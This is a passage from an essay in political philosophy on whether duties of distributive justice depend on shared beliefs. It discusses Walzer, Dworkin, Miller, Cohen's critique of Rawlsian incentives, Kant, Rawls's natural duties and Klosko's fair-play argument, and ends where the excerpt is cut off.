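People in modern societies disagree about justice more often than they unite behind something terrible. Dworkin thought this disagreement made Walzer's theory useless for a country like the United States. Walzer had written that a society is just if its members live "in a way faithful to the shared understandings of the members", and that where they disagree, the society should be faithful to the disagreements by providing "alternative distributions", among other things. Dworkin asked whether this meant providing medical care for the poor in some cities but not in others. He argued that if justice only means following shared understandings, people who share none have nothing to argue about, and politics can only be a selfish struggle.

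Walzer replied in The New York Review of Books that July. He said that people within one tradition can interpret it differently, as Americans do when they argue about affirmative action. Both sides in that argument still accept that offices should go, more or less, to the talented. People from radically different traditions may share much less and may have to negotiate a political settlement instead. To explain how one interpretation could be better than another, he borrowed Dworkin's Hercules, an imaginary judge of superhuman learning who decides hard cases by looking for the principles that underlie the legal system. Walzer thought social critics should do the same with a society's institutions and ideas, though they would never reach a final answer.

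Dworkin answered that Hercules could not help. Americans pay for some medical care for people in need, but they have always let the rich buy much better care. Their traditions might treat medicine as a need, in which case they have failed to live up to them. The traditions might instead leave medicine to the market, with the public programmes as inconsistent exceptions, or they might support the existing mixture. When several readings fit the record about equally well, Hercules picks the one that comes closest to what justice requires in the abstract. If Walzer's critic does the same, there is a standard of justice that does not depend on any society's conventions. Otherwise, Walzer has to explain why a reading that supports a national health service is better than one that supports leaving things as they are. Dworkin suspected him of assuming that a community which treats medicine partly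 as a need must treat it entirely as one. Walzer denied this but offered no other way of choosing between the readings.

Dworkin had the better of the argument about medicine. The American record rules out some readings, such as that Americans treat surgery as a reward for piety, but it does not settle which is right among those that Americans dispute. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, similarly objected that Walzer took too little account of social diversity and offered no clear method for resolving conflict. Reiner is more hopeful, arguing that Walzer's approach can uncover deep agreement beneath surface disputes. It may sometimes do so, but as Dworkin observed, American liberals and religious conservatives can agree that the state must act justly towards everyone and still disagree sharply about what that involves.

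Unequal power is a problem for Walzer's view as well as Harman's. Walzer wrote that rich and powerful elites have often distorted the distribution of goods such as security and salvation, and that moral philosophers should expose this. He also held that his view lets us deny that a distribution is just when one side has imposed it on another. But people who can distort who gets a good can often also influence what it means to others, by running the schools or owning the newspapers. A philosopher trying to expose the distortion therefore needs a way to tell an understanding that people would share anyway from one that the powerful have taught them.

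For Walzer, the tenth earner's denial does not decide what she owes. If her society's laws and habits show that it treats the households' shortages as needs for the community to meet, she owes the 10 and has misunderstood her own society. She may dispute that reading by arguing that her neighbours have always thought of such gifts as generosity. If her interpretation is better, the nine who accept the duty are mistaken. The answer could change in another society with the same incomes and shortages but a different history. If she comes from a radically different tradition, Walzer would want a negotiated settlement, though this would not give her a veto.

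### Popular beliefs as evidence

The British political theorist David Miller gave popular beliefs a more modest role. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) he argued that philosophers should test theories of justice against evidence, including surveys and experiments, of what ordinary people think is fair. On his view, popular beliefs are evidence for a theory, but they do not make it true. A philosopher can therefore give less weight to beliefs that rest on factual mistakes or self-interest. The villagers' approval of caste would be poor evidence that caste is fair if it depended on false ideas about birth and purity.

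In five studies with 21,515 participants, researchers found two separable types of belief about distributive justice. One favours equality and meeting needs and reflects a focus on society's well-being, while the other favours rewarding merit and reflects a focus on society's power. The researchers offered this as a less pessimistic explanation of why people disagree about distribution. Opponents often suspect each other of bad motives, but they may simply value different things in their society.

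In one study of about 5,600 people, those who scored higher on one of the two types tended to score higher on the other, with a correlation of 0.49 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). Many people evidently care about both need and merit. This fits Miller's theory fairly well, because he thought need, desert and equality are all principles of justice, each suited to a different kind of relationship. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to use shared beliefs to settle a particular tax, because two people can agree that need and merit both matter and still disagree about whether a household that is 20 short should get 20, 14 or nothing from people who worked for their money.

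A majority vote would produce a figure, but neither Walzer nor Miller thought a majority is right just because it is larger. The studies are also weak evidence for the kind of agreement Harman had in mind, because they measured what people judge to be right or fair. Someone can rate equality as very important on a questionnaire without intending to give up anything for it.

Miller could count the tenth earner's opinion as evidence alongside everyone else's. He could also accept that she might be right and the other nine wrong, for example if they had misunderstood how the households came to be poor. They have not misunderstood that here, since the households are poor through no fault of their own, so she would need to find some other mistake.

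## The view that people's motives decide whether inequality is fair

Unlike Harman and Walzer, G. A. Cohen, a Canadian political philosopher who taught at Oxford, thought that principles of justice are correct or incorrect regardless of what any person or group believes. But he also thought that good laws are not enough to make a society just, because the shares people end up with depend partly on what they are willing to do for one another. On his view, the same pay gap can be fair or unfair depending on why the better paid insist on it.

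### The argument for lower top taxes

Cohen's Stanford lectures, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), start from a British tax cut. In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's chancellor, lowered the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. The moral premise of one common defence of the cut was that inequalities are just when they make the worst-off people better off. The factual premise was that talented rich people produce more when the top rate is 40 per cent than when it is 60, and that the worst off gain from this through higher tax revenue or better jobs. The conclusion was that the rate should not go back up.

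The moral premise is close to Rawls's difference principle, so the defence can attract people on the left who reject the idea that the rich deserve their money. Cohen himself accepted the difference principle, and he assumed the factual premise was true to see what would follow.

Suppose a lawyer working full hours earns £100,000 above the threshold for the top tax rate. If the rate rises to 60 per cent, she will cut her hours and earn only £60,000 above the threshold.

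| What the lawyer does | Top-rate tax she pays | What she keeps of this income |
|---|---|---|
| Works full hours at 60 per cent | £60,000 | £40,000 |
| Works full hours at 40 per cent | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| Works shorter hours at 60 per cent | £36,000 | £24,000 |

Because the high earner would work less at the higher tax rate, the lower rate brings in £4,000 more for the poor. But if she kept working as before at the higher rate, the poor would get £20,000 more than they do under the lower one, and she would still be far richer than they are. The usual defence of the tax cut leaves out this possibility, as though she could not choose her hours.

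### Saying it to the person who loses

Cohen proposed the interpersonal test, which an argument for a policy passes if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other member. Suppose a lawyer tells a pensioner who cannot afford to heat her flat to oppose a tax rise, because the lawyer would work less if taxes went up and there would be less money for fuel allowances. The pensioner can ask why the lawyer, who would be comfortable either way, would work less. The lawyer cannot answer that the inequality is necessary to help the poor, because her own choice to work less is part of what makes it necessary.

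Cohen compared this with a kidnapper's argument that children should be with their parents, this child will come home only if the parents pay, and so the parents should pay. A family friend could decently say this, but the kidnapper could not, because he is the reason the second premise is true. Cohen argued that in both cases a speaker treats his own choice as a fact that everybody else has to live with, though he did not think high earners are as bad as kidnappers. The pensioner may still be wise to vote for the lower rate, just as the parents may be wise to pay.

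The lawyer's case differs from the kidnapper's in two obvious ways. First, no single lawyer makes the factual premise true, since one person's shorter hours hardly affect the public finances. Cohen replied that a member of a large gang of kidnappers could say the same about his own contribution, and it would not excuse him. Second, and more seriously, a kidnapper has no right to keep the child, whereas the lawyer has at least some right to decide how much she works. If she adds that she fully owns what she earns, as Nozick would, or that she deserves it, she has given the pensioner an answer. Cohen thought it a bad answer, but he did not claim that it fails his test. He aimed the test only at people who, like Rawls, defend incentives without such claims, so it does not work against a convinced libertarian.

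Where the test applies, failing it shows a lack of community, by which Cohen meant that people do not treat one another as owed a justification. In the 1960s British governments worried about how international bankers, the "gnomes of Zurich", would react to their policies. Nobody expected the bankers to justify themselves to British voters, because they were outsiders to be placated. Cohen thought the incentives argument puts a country's own high earners in the same position. He noticed that his colleagues spoke of themselves as outsiders when they argued for better university pay, saying "academics will go abroad" and not "we'll go abroad".

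### Good reasons for higher pay

Some people can explain to the pensioner why they want more. An overworked surgeon might lead a miserable life without high pay to make up for it. Cohen had no objection to paying her more, because a comparison of how well off people are should include what they have to do for their money. The extra pay then brings her closer to equality with others. He thought such cases were uncommon among the highly paid, whose jobs are usually more satisfying than other people's.

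Others might say that they are unable to work as hard for less. Executives may need expensive holidays to recover, but Cohen pointed out that they could afford them at the 60 per cent rate. It is harder to dismiss the claim that people cannot summon the same energy without the prospect of a large reward. Cohen attributed most of this to habit and to people's belief that they are entitled to high pay, both of which a different upbringing could change. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who commented on the lectures, objected that some runners reach their best times only in competition, and that money might likewise bring out efforts people cannot produce at will. He asked for "at least the rudiments of a serious psychology of egalitarianism". Cohen accepted the criticism and admitted that he could not yet meet it. But he observed that runners want to win, which suggests that people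 can make enormous efforts for reasons other than money.

Cohen also granted that everyone may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, even when this leaves the badly off worse off than they need to be. He thought this permission was too modest to justify anything like the gap between rich and poor in Britain. Much of the later debate is about how much self-interest it allows.

### Two meanings of "necessary"

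Cohen distinguished two readings of the claim that an inequality is necessary to help the worst off. On the lax reading, an inequality counts as necessary even if the worst off need it only because talented people refuse to work as hard without it. On the strict reading, it counts only if the worst off would need it whatever talented people chose to do.

In the earlier society of two equal groups, both readings allow the gap of 90 to 60 if the extra work is so unpleasant that 90 merely compensates for it. If the productive group would be content with 75 but demands 90 because it can get it, only the lax reading allows the gap.

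Cohen argued that people who really believe in the difference principle must accept the strict reading. He imagined a doctor who could get a hospital job at £40,000, when £15,000 would cover what she needs to do the work and compensate her for any special burdens. If she took the lower salary, £25,000 would be free for other uses. Cohen asked how she could say that justice forbids inequalities that harm the badly off, claim to act justly in her own life, and still take the £40,000. She might reply that justice lets her balance their interests against her own. Cohen allowed that this could be a respectable view of justice, but it differs from the lax reading, which lets her take whatever the market offers after tax. That might be more or less than a reasonable balance would give her.

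Rawls had left himself open to this argument. He wrote that citizens of a just society act from its principles in their daily lives, and he compared the difference principle to the attitude of a family whose members do not want to gain unless the others gain too. Cohen tested the comparison with an example of two brothers in New York whose levels of well-being are 6 and 5. They would be at 10 and 6 in Chicago, and at 8 and 7 in Boston. If the better-off brother proposes Chicago, both gain, but he would show little brotherly concern, since the other would be better off in Boston.

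Cohen's argument did not commit him to reversing the tax cut. He thought it could be reckless to refuse the talented incentives if they will not change, since doing so may only hurt the poor. He cited the Bolshevik Nikolai Bukharin, who told Russia's richer peasants to enrich themselves but did not think justice required it. In such conditions, incentives may be "the best injustice we can get". Rawls and Cohen could therefore vote for the same tax rate and still disagree about whether the resulting society was just.

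### What a change of attitude can alter

In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), the book in which he developed the lectures, Cohen argued that ultimate principles do not depend on facts of any kind, including facts about what people believe. So he did not make justice depend on people's outlook, as Harman did, even though much in his account depends on what talented people are willing to do. For example, the fact that people rely on promises supports keeping them only if we should not let down people who rely on us. If another fact supports this further principle, we can ask what makes that fact relevant, and Cohen thought that these questions must end in a principle that rests on no facts.

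Cohen's own ultimate principle was that inequality is unfair if no choice, fault or desert of the people concerned can justify it. In a passage that Mises Daily quotes, he added that "nothing can remove that particular injustice". If all ten earners stopped believing that they owed the households anything, Harman would say that the agreement had ended, and the duty with it. Cohen would say that the households' claim was as strong as before, though people would be much less likely to meet it.

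Attitudes matter because governments cannot produce a just distribution by themselves. Cohen thought that a society also needs an egalitarian ethos, a shared outlook that leads people to limit what they ask for in their own economic lives. In his view, people would mostly follow habits of restraint without thinking about it, much as they now follow habits of honesty. They would not have to worry about the poor before every purchase or pay negotiation, a requirement that liberals such as Thomas Nagel would find oppressive.

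He said only that a just society is "normally" impossible without such an ethos. He allowed that selfish bargaining might not harm justice if everyone had the same talents and tastes and started with the same wealth. This suggests that he valued the ethos mainly for its effect on people's shares. He could then accept that a tax that left everyone with the right amount had produced a just distribution, even if taxpayers resented it, while regretting that they felt so little community with the people it helped.

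### The doctor who would rather garden

Even people who share Cohen's principle may worry that it would leave them little freedom to choose their work. In chapter 5 of the book, he considered a woman who could be a doctor or a gardener. *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection* (Lang 2016) describes her preferences and the salaries, and *Unfree and Equal* (Lauer 2011) adds how the community would rank the same options.

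| Job and salary | Her ranking | The community's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor at £50,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Gardener at £20,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Doctor at £20,000 | 3 | 1 |

The equal salary in this society is £20,000. Even at that salary, she would enjoy being a doctor much more than most people enjoy their work, but she likes gardening better.

Three attractive aims seem to conflict: equality, free choice of occupation, and Pareto efficiency, which rules out an outcome if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose a woman could work as a gardener or a doctor. If everyone gets £20,000 and she may choose, she gardens, although both she and her would-be patients would be better off if she practised medicine for £50,000. Paying her £50,000 to be a doctor is efficient and leaves her free to choose, but it is unequal. Ordering her to be a doctor for £20,000 is equal and efficient,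 but it takes away her choice.

Cohen's solution was that she might choose to be a doctor for £20,000 because she thinks it right. Nobody has forced her, her pay is equal and the patients have their doctor. He rejected "both Stalinist force and Rawlsian inducement". The philosopher John Holbo explained the idea by saying that someone who believes in helping old ladies across the road does not lose any freedom when an old lady turns up. Olson (2017), in *Solving which trilemma?*, describes the debate since then as a contest between this solution and Rawls's, which gives up equality by allowing incentives.

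Lang objects that a moral rule can restrict our freedom even if we follow it willingly, and that this may be a reason to reject the rule. Cohen had replied that nobody complains of being made unfree by the rule against murder. But a defender of a rule against sex before marriage could say the same, and most people would answer that the rule is wrong because it interferes too much in people's lives. A duty to take the most useful job might be wrong for the same reason. Lang is right that the comparison with murder does not prove that the gardener has a duty to become a doctor, but Cohen's solution to the puzzle does not depend on proving this. If she believes she has the duty and acts on it, society can have equality, efficiency and free choice together. In a similar spirit, Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, argues that citizens of a Rawlsian society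 could justify accepting incentives to one another.

Cohen gave several reasons not to force her to be a doctor, even if justice requires her to be one. He thought that people would hide their talents to avoid conscription, that officials would lack the information to assign jobs well and would have to pry into what pleases and bores each person, and that anyone under threat would find it hard to act from a sense of justice. Lang doubts this last point, since most of us refrain from murder because it is wrong, even though the law would also punish us for it. He also notes Cohen's concession that, if the information problems disappeared, there would be nothing wrong with laws that allocated jobs without coercion. Lang thinks the state could enforce a just law of that kind, which leads back to conscription. That does not quite follow, since some duties of justice, like keeping a promise to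 help a friend move house, are not enforceable. Still, Cohen needed to explain why choosing a career is like keeping such a promise and paying tax is not, and he admitted that his thoughts on the matter were unfinished.

### Carens and equal income after tax

Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, argues that a gardener who is willing to become a doctor also has to find out whether she is needed as one, and usually can't. If enough people are already training, she may as well garden, but if too few are, one more volunteer will not solve the problem, and the government should raise doctors' pay. In a market, people can learn from high wages which skills are scarce, and a society that paid everyone the same would lose that information.

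The political theorist Joseph Carens had proposed a way to keep it in *Equality, Moral Incentives, and the Market* (1981). Employers would compete for workers and offer different wages, as they do now, but taxes would leave everyone with the same income. People would regard it as their duty to earn as much as they reasonably could before tax, so they would still look for the jobs in which others most valued their work. Suppose there is one doctor on £50,000 for every five gardeners on £20,000. Everyone takes home the average, £25,000. A gardener who retrains as a doctor adds £30,000 a year to the common pool, and she can see this from the advertised wages.

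The scheme depends entirely on people's sense of duty, because in a country of a million workers, one worker's decision to retrain would raise her own income by three pence a year. Holbo thought it far-fetched that people would behave this way if they were "only playing for 'monopoly money'". Chris Bertram replied under Holbo's post that Cohen did not need to predict this, only to show that people with the right ideals could respond to wages without keeping them. This possibility is enough to show that equality need not make a market useless, though a government would want better evidence before trying the scheme. Another participant objected that if everyone could count on the same income for life, people would have little reason to save for old age, and a fall in the birth rate could leave too few workers to pay for the retired. Cohen thought that Carens's book had substantial flaws, but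 he also called it "a profound and pioneering work".

### Estlund's other motives

Under Cohen's ethos, it is wrong to hold out for more money out of greed. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out that people have many better reasons for wanting money. In *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls* (1998), he argued that anyone who lets people favour themselves to some extent must also let them favour those they love and act on other moral concerns, both those that outweigh the needs of the worst off and some that do not. Someone who has carelessly driven over a rich neighbour's garden, for example, ought to spend his evenings repairing it, even if he could do more for the poor by working overtime.

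Estlund's main example is Paul, who enjoys running a small restaurant for $30,000 a year. His brother Peter keeps house for them both, which he finds rather a burden. Paul has always wanted to be a doctor in a poor area and would do it for about the same pay if he had only himself to support. But Peter wants to be a musician, and Paul thinks it would be unfair to pursue a second dream before his brother has pursued a first. To pay for both dreams, he will not become a doctor for less than $100,000. The poor therefore get a doctor only if he becomes much richer than they are, even though he is hardly greedy. Other people might hold out for higher pay to keep an ageing mother in her own home, or to visit a distant friend as often as he visits them.

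These examples show that an ethos of fraternity would not remove every demand for unequal pay. Estlund thought that nobody knows how much inequality would remain, and that reasonable citizens may always disagree about it. Cohen could answer that a reasonable allowance for one's brother still limits what people may ask for, whereas the lax principle sets no limit. How generous the allowance should be probably depends on how badly off the worst off are. If Paul's patients are cold and hungry, Peter's music looks like a poor reason for taking another $70,000. Paul's loyalty to his brother counts for more if the patients are comfortable, and Cohen said that giving the worst off absolute priority seems fanatical when they are not doing too badly.

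Estlund concluded that if so many decent motives can produce inequality, the difference principle may allow a great deal of it, which should worry Rawls's admirers as much as Cohen's. He looked for a firmer limit on inequality in Rawls's principle of equal basic liberties, because the owner of a television station has far more political influence than a citizen with only a vote.

### Duties that nobody can check

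The political philosopher Andrew Williams defended Rawls in another way, in "Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity" (1998). He argued that principles of social justice should apply to public rules, meaning that people can know what the rules require and check whether they are followed. A tax law can meet this condition, but an egalitarian ethos cannot, because what it requires of the doctor-gardener depends on how much she dislikes medicine and how far she may favour herself. Her neighbours cannot observe either, and she may be unsure of both herself.

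Cohen replied that people can follow and recognise a standard that nobody can state precisely. He also denied that a demand of justice must be easy to check. In wartime Britain everyone was supposed to "do their bit". No official could have said exactly how much that was for each household, but people still made sacrifices and could tell when a neighbour was plainly shirking. Couples share housework by a similarly imprecise standard. These examples support him about clear cases, but they give less support in the gardener's case, because growing vegetables is not plainly selfish.

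Being unable to check on others matters most to people like the eighth earner, who will pay only if everyone else does. His doubts about the others do not excuse him if duties of justice are the same whatever other people do. *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) argues that some duties of justice hold only if others reciprocate, and that this is part of what justice between members of a society involves, not just a means of keeping the society stable. On this view, a doctor might have no duty to accept £20,000 while her colleagues quietly take £50,000, so she would need some way of knowing what they do. This is a better reason for Williams's demand for public rules, at least for duties that depend on reciprocity.

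Perhaps the law could satisfy the strict principle without any ethos. A tax authority that knew the gardener's abilities could charge her £30,000 a year whatever job she took. As a doctor she would keep £20,000, and as a gardener she would owe £10,000 more than she earned, so she would choose medicine even if she didn't care about equality. But the authority would have to find out what she could do, and she would have good reason to hide it. Her legal freedom to garden would also be worth very little. Cohen cited hidden information as one reason a just society normally needs an ethos.

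Scheffler returned to the dispute in "Is the Basic Structure Basic?" (2006), where he defended Rawls's focus on institutions. People have many values besides distributive justice, so it may be reasonable to make institutions responsible for fair shares so that individuals have more room for family, friendship and their own projects. This explains why someone might want such a division of labour, but it does not show that the division will work when talented people use their freedom to bargain for as much as they can get.

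### Narveson's choice

The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson noticed the problem with incentives before Cohen did. In 1978 he published a short dialogue, which Cohen later quoted, between a well-off man who wants a bigger share for working harder and a worse-off man who asks why he needs it. The well-off man can say only that he is built that way, and he finally admits that he doesn't care all that much about justice. In *Cohen on Rawls on Incentives and Equality*, Narveson (2012) agrees with Cohen that Rawls cannot start from equality and then let people depart from it because they want more. Justice is supposed to restrain self-interest, so self-interest cannot excuse an injustice.

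Narveson would give up the starting point. Rawls ranked equal liberty above the difference principle, and Narveson thinks that liberty should include the freedom to trade one's work on whatever terms others will accept. High earners would then have a right to what they can get, which leaves no role for the difference principle. Rawls counted the right to hold personal property among the basic liberties but not a right to own the means of production, a distinction Narveson finds arbitrary. He also rejects Rawls's reason for wanting to limit the effects of talent, which is that nobody deserves to be born gifted. In Narveson's view, this does not show that gifted people wrong anyone by profiting from their gifts.

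That last point is correct, and Cohen needed his further principle about undeserved inequality to answer it. Narveson complains that this principle is only an intuition, which Cohen admitted some readers would not share. But anyone who does not already think that people have a right to whatever they can earn in a free market can make the same complaint about Narveson's idea of liberty. He and Cohen agree that Rawls's middle position is unstable, but that does not tell us whether to replace it with Cohen's view or Narveson's. Readers will be inclined to side with Cohen if they think the lawyer owes the pensioner an explanation, and with Narveson if they think her hours are nobody else's business.

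## The view that fair shares hold whatever anyone believes

Cohen thought people's motives could make a pay gap unfair, but he did not think people could get rid of a duty by ceasing to believe in it. Many philosophers who reject his egalitarian ethos agree on this point. They think the tenth earner owes her 10 just as the other nine do, and that she is wrong to deny it.

### What the households can claim

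Suppose an article persuades the tenth earner in March that she owes the money, and a friend talks her out of it in September. If duties followed beliefs, each household would have had a claim to 2 more between March and September than before or after, even though its rent, wages and children had not changed. The household would then have something closer to a favour, which the giver can withdraw after thinking it over, than to a claim.

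A debt does not depend on whether the debtor believes he owes it. If a bank pays 1,000 into a man's account by mistake and he honestly takes it for a bonus, he owes it back from the first day, and still owes it even if nobody ever convinces him. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, makes a similar point about people who are unwilling to do what justice requires. The people they owe keep their claim, because the will of the person who must pay has no more authority over what justice requires than the will of the person who should receive. The same seems true of opinions. The households also have opinions about the 10, and it is hard to see why hers should settle the matter just because she is holding the money.

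Some claims begin with a decision by the person who must pay. In the town whose residents had all joined a treatment fund, the patient has a claim because they joined. No member can cancel that claim by deciding, in the week of the diagnosis, that the fund was a bad idea. So a claim may depend on what the payer once did, but it cannot depend on whether she still agrees with it. This does not show that the five households have a claim. Engelhardt would say that they have none, and that the seven earners are doing them a favour. Anyone who disagrees needs to explain where the tenth earner's duty comes from, if not from her own decision.

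### Kant on taxing the wealthy

Immanuel Kant gave one explanation in the "Doctrine of Right" (1797), his main work on law and the state. He wrote that a government may "constrain the wealthy to provide the means of sustenance" to people who cannot meet their most basic needs (translation quoted in Davies 2020, *Kant on Welfare*). His stated reason was that the wealthy have acquired an obligation to the commonwealth because they depend on the state's protection. He wanted the money to come from compulsory taxes and not only from gifts. He ruled out lotteries because they make more people poor, and he distrusted permanent charitable endowments because he feared they would let lazy people make a living from poverty.

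Reading this as enforced charity does not fit the rest of Kant's philosophy. As Davies explains, Kant thought the duty to help others concerns the principles a person acts on, and nobody can force another person to adopt a principle. The duty also leaves people free to choose whom to help and how. Someone might lend things or give their time, so there is no fixed sum for a tax office to collect. Davies adds that if the state could enforce a duty merely because it was a duty, it could make us go to the gym.

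Mikalsen (2025), in *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, defends a better reading, shared by other Kant scholars including Ernest Weinrib, Helga Varden and Arthur Ripstein. It starts from an innate right to freedom, by which Kant meant independence from other people's choices. To pursue their own purposes, people must be able to own things. But when one person owns a field, everybody else acquires a duty to keep off it, and Kant thought that only a public authority acting for all of them could make such duties conclusive. After a few generations of trade, even if nobody cheats, some people may own a great deal and others nothing, and those with nothing will survive only if some owner decides to help. A legal system that exists to make people independent will then have put some of them at the mercy of others. To be entitled to enforce property at all, the state must therefore guarantee everyone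 legal access to what they need.

On this reading, the households' claim is against the state, and the earner's duty is to the state that protects her 100. Private people do no legal wrong by ignoring the poor, so until there is a tax, the tenth earner owes the households nothing as a matter of justice. Kant would still have thought she had an ethical duty to help people. Edmundson (2013), in *Ought We to Do What We Ought to be Made to Do?*, doubts that anyone can be in this position, since reasons strong enough to justify compelling someone to do something should also give that person a duty to do it.

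Kant's argument also implies that generosity cannot solve the problem. Suppose the tenth earner relents, the eighth and ninth pay up, and all ten gladly give 10. Each household gets its full 20, but the earners might feel differently next winter. Nozick would find nothing to correct. Someone who cares about the spirit in which people give would prefer this society to one that raised the same 100 by taxing resentful earners. Kant's argument supports the tax, because the households could then count on the money however the earners felt.

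Davies doubts that poverty makes people dependent in the way the argument needs. Ripstein had compared the poor to landless people in a world where all land is private, who do wrong by standing anywhere without the owner's permission. Davies objects that a poor person lacks resources rather than permission, since she may do what she likes with her own body and the little she owns. Mikalsen replies that the two cases need not match in every respect, so long as the property system leaves both people unable to maintain their independence. I think the cases are also closer than Davies allows. Property law often keeps a hungry person from eating the bread in a shop, so she lacks permission too.

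Another of Davies's objections is harder to answer. Kant held that people can acquire things, though insecurely, before there is a state, and that all duties of right are duties to refrain from something. A tax for the poor therefore seems to take what already belonged to the earner. Mikalsen answers that property becomes conclusive only under a legitimate state, and that a state which leaves people at the mercy of others is not yet legitimate. Kant scholars will keep arguing about whether Kant could say this. For other readers, it may be enough that an owner who relies on the police to keep hungry people away from her money can't easily claim that their hunger has nothing to do with her.

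The guarantee covers basic needs, and the five households are short of nothing else. Mikalsen would go further and reduce the largest fortunes, arguing that the very rich can buy influence over the laws everyone has to obey.

### Rawls's natural duties

The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) distinguishes obligations, which people incur by doing something, from natural duties, which they have whatever they do. Promising, marrying, taking public office and joining a game all create obligations. The natural duties include not being cruel, not injuring people, and helping someone in need or danger when we can do so without excessive risk or loss. A bully cannot defend himself by saying that he never promised not to be cruel. Rawls remarked that a promise not to kill anyone would normally be "ludicrously redundant".

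Rawls thought the most important natural duty, for a theory of justice, was to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us. This duty also requires us to help set up just arrangements that do not exist yet, if doing so is not too great a burden on us. If the tax of 10 is part of a just system, the tenth earner must pay it. If there is no tax, she should help to bring one in, even if only by voting for it. Marlene Engelhorn did more than that, spending three years campaigning for a tax on people like herself. The duty to help people in need might require the tenth earner to give the 10 even without a tax, since losing a tenth of a comfortable income is hardly excessive, but Rawls did not specify how large a loss would be excessive.

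To justify these duties, Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they had to set the terms of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it. This agreement is imaginary, whereas Harman's consists of intentions that real people have, so nobody is exempt from Rawls's for lacking the right intentions. Rawls saw no inconsistency in using an imaginary agreement to justify duties that need no agreement. The people in his thought experiment can choose principles that bind everyone unconditionally, just as a parliament can pass a law that binds people who voted against it.

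Calling a duty natural does not show that a particular tax is just, and the tenth earner thinks this one isn't. On Rawls's argument, though, she can't object merely that she never agreed to support the households. She has to show that a system which takes 10 from her for their benefit is unjust, perhaps by defending Nozick's claim that her whole pre-tax income belongs to her. If that defence fails, she owes the money, even if she offered the defence sincerely.

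### Fair play and the public address system

Another reason for the duty is closer to everyday morality. In 1955 the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that when people restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Most of us think this way about a passenger who never buys a ticket. The train would run without her fare, but she is taking advantage of everyone who paid.

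Nozick thought the principle implied obligations that people don't have. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the street, and each of the 364 others gives up a day to run it. You have sometimes listened at your window and enjoyed it. Nozick thought you need not give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't simply hand you benefits and then demand something in return. He also asked whether a resident who doesn't much care about clean streets, and refuses to take a turn sweeping them, must "imagine dirt" when crossing the road so as not to enjoy the cleanliness for free. Rawls also limited the principle, to people who have voluntarily accepted a scheme's benefits or taken advantage of its opportunities. He concluded that it gives most citizens no obligation to the state, though the natural duty of justice still binds them.

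Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, noticed that Nozick's examples all involve things people can easily do without. He asked readers to imagine a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants organise compulsory military service, with yearly reserve duty until a fairly advanced age. One man would rather go about his business. He never asked anyone to defend him, and enough others are serving to keep him safe. Klosko thought it obvious that he must do his part, and few readers will disagree. In a milder example, a farming region in a drought bans watering lawns and washing cars, and allows residents to wash dishes only once a day. Someone who secretly waters his lawn is also a free rider, whether or not he agreed to the ban.

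Klosko accepted that people should decide for themselves whether to contribute to goods that a group can withhold from outsiders. If four people dig a well, they can refuse water to a fifth who would not dig, so the fifth has a real choice. Nobody can withhold an army's protection or clean air from one resident. For goods of that kind, Klosko held that a person has a duty to contribute, even without consenting, if three conditions are met: the good is indispensable to an acceptable life for everyone in the community, its benefits clearly outweigh its costs, and the scheme shares out both fairly. The second condition explains why, as Klosko wrote, "hopeless causes require volunteers." The defenders of the Alamo, whom a far stronger Mexican army had surrounded in 1836, could not have obliged an unwilling comrade to stay and fight. Their freedom was worth a great deal, but they had almost no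 chance of keeping it.

A person's beliefs play a small part in this theory. Klosko judged what people need by what it is reasonable to believe. He allowed that someone with very unusual beliefs might benefit so little from a good that they would owe nothing for it. They would be exempt because the scheme had failed to benefit them, and merely denying the duty would not be enough.

### From defence to redistribution

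Klosko's examples refute the claim that only consent can create a duty to contribute. They give much weaker support for such a duty in the case of the five households, and he did not argue otherwise. The reluctant soldier is defending himself along with everyone else, whereas the tenth earner pays 10 and gets no food parcel. She might value the scheme as insurance in case she is ever poor herself, but an insurance fund, like the well, can exclude people who never joined, so she could choose to take the risk.

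Klosko did extend his argument to less essential goods, such as parks, public transport and education. He argued that once people owe support to a scheme that provides something indispensable, they must also contribute to its extras, unless they show that the whole package costs them more than it is worth or has become unfair. Suppose that defence, courts and clean water are worth 40 to the tenth earner and cost her 15. If the state adds the 10 for the households, she still gains 15, so she could object only by showing that the arrangement is unfair. But the public address system run by Nozick's neighbours would pass the same test if the defence ministry ran it instead. Her surplus from one service is a weak reason to charge her for another that she doesn't want.

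A more promising argument starts from what the households already contribute, which is their own obedience to the property rules. Five households that are short of food leave the ten earners' money alone, and the tenth earner gains from their restraint just as the reluctant soldier gains from the army. By Hart's principle, she owes them something in return. Klosko also held that people's obligations to a scheme lapse if it distributes benefits and burdens too unfairly, so if the earners offer the households too little, they may not be entitled to the households' obedience. The political theorist Carole Pateman had argued that existing societies treat the poor and minorities too unfairly for the principle to bind them. Klosko replied that she had not shown the unfairness to be great enough to dissolve all obligations.

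But Nozick and Rawls would disagree about what counts as a fair return for the households' restraint. Nozick would say that the households already have it, because the earners also leave the households' few possessions alone. Rawls would use the difference principle to set the terms. Hart's principle cannot decide between them, since it requires us to do our fair share without specifying how large that share is. It supports redistribution only if we add a separate standard of fairness.

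### The doctor with three drugs

Someone who thinks the tenth earner owes the money may still hesitate to say that she ought to pay it. She has thought carefully and concluded that the 10 is hers, so paying would mean acting against her conscience.

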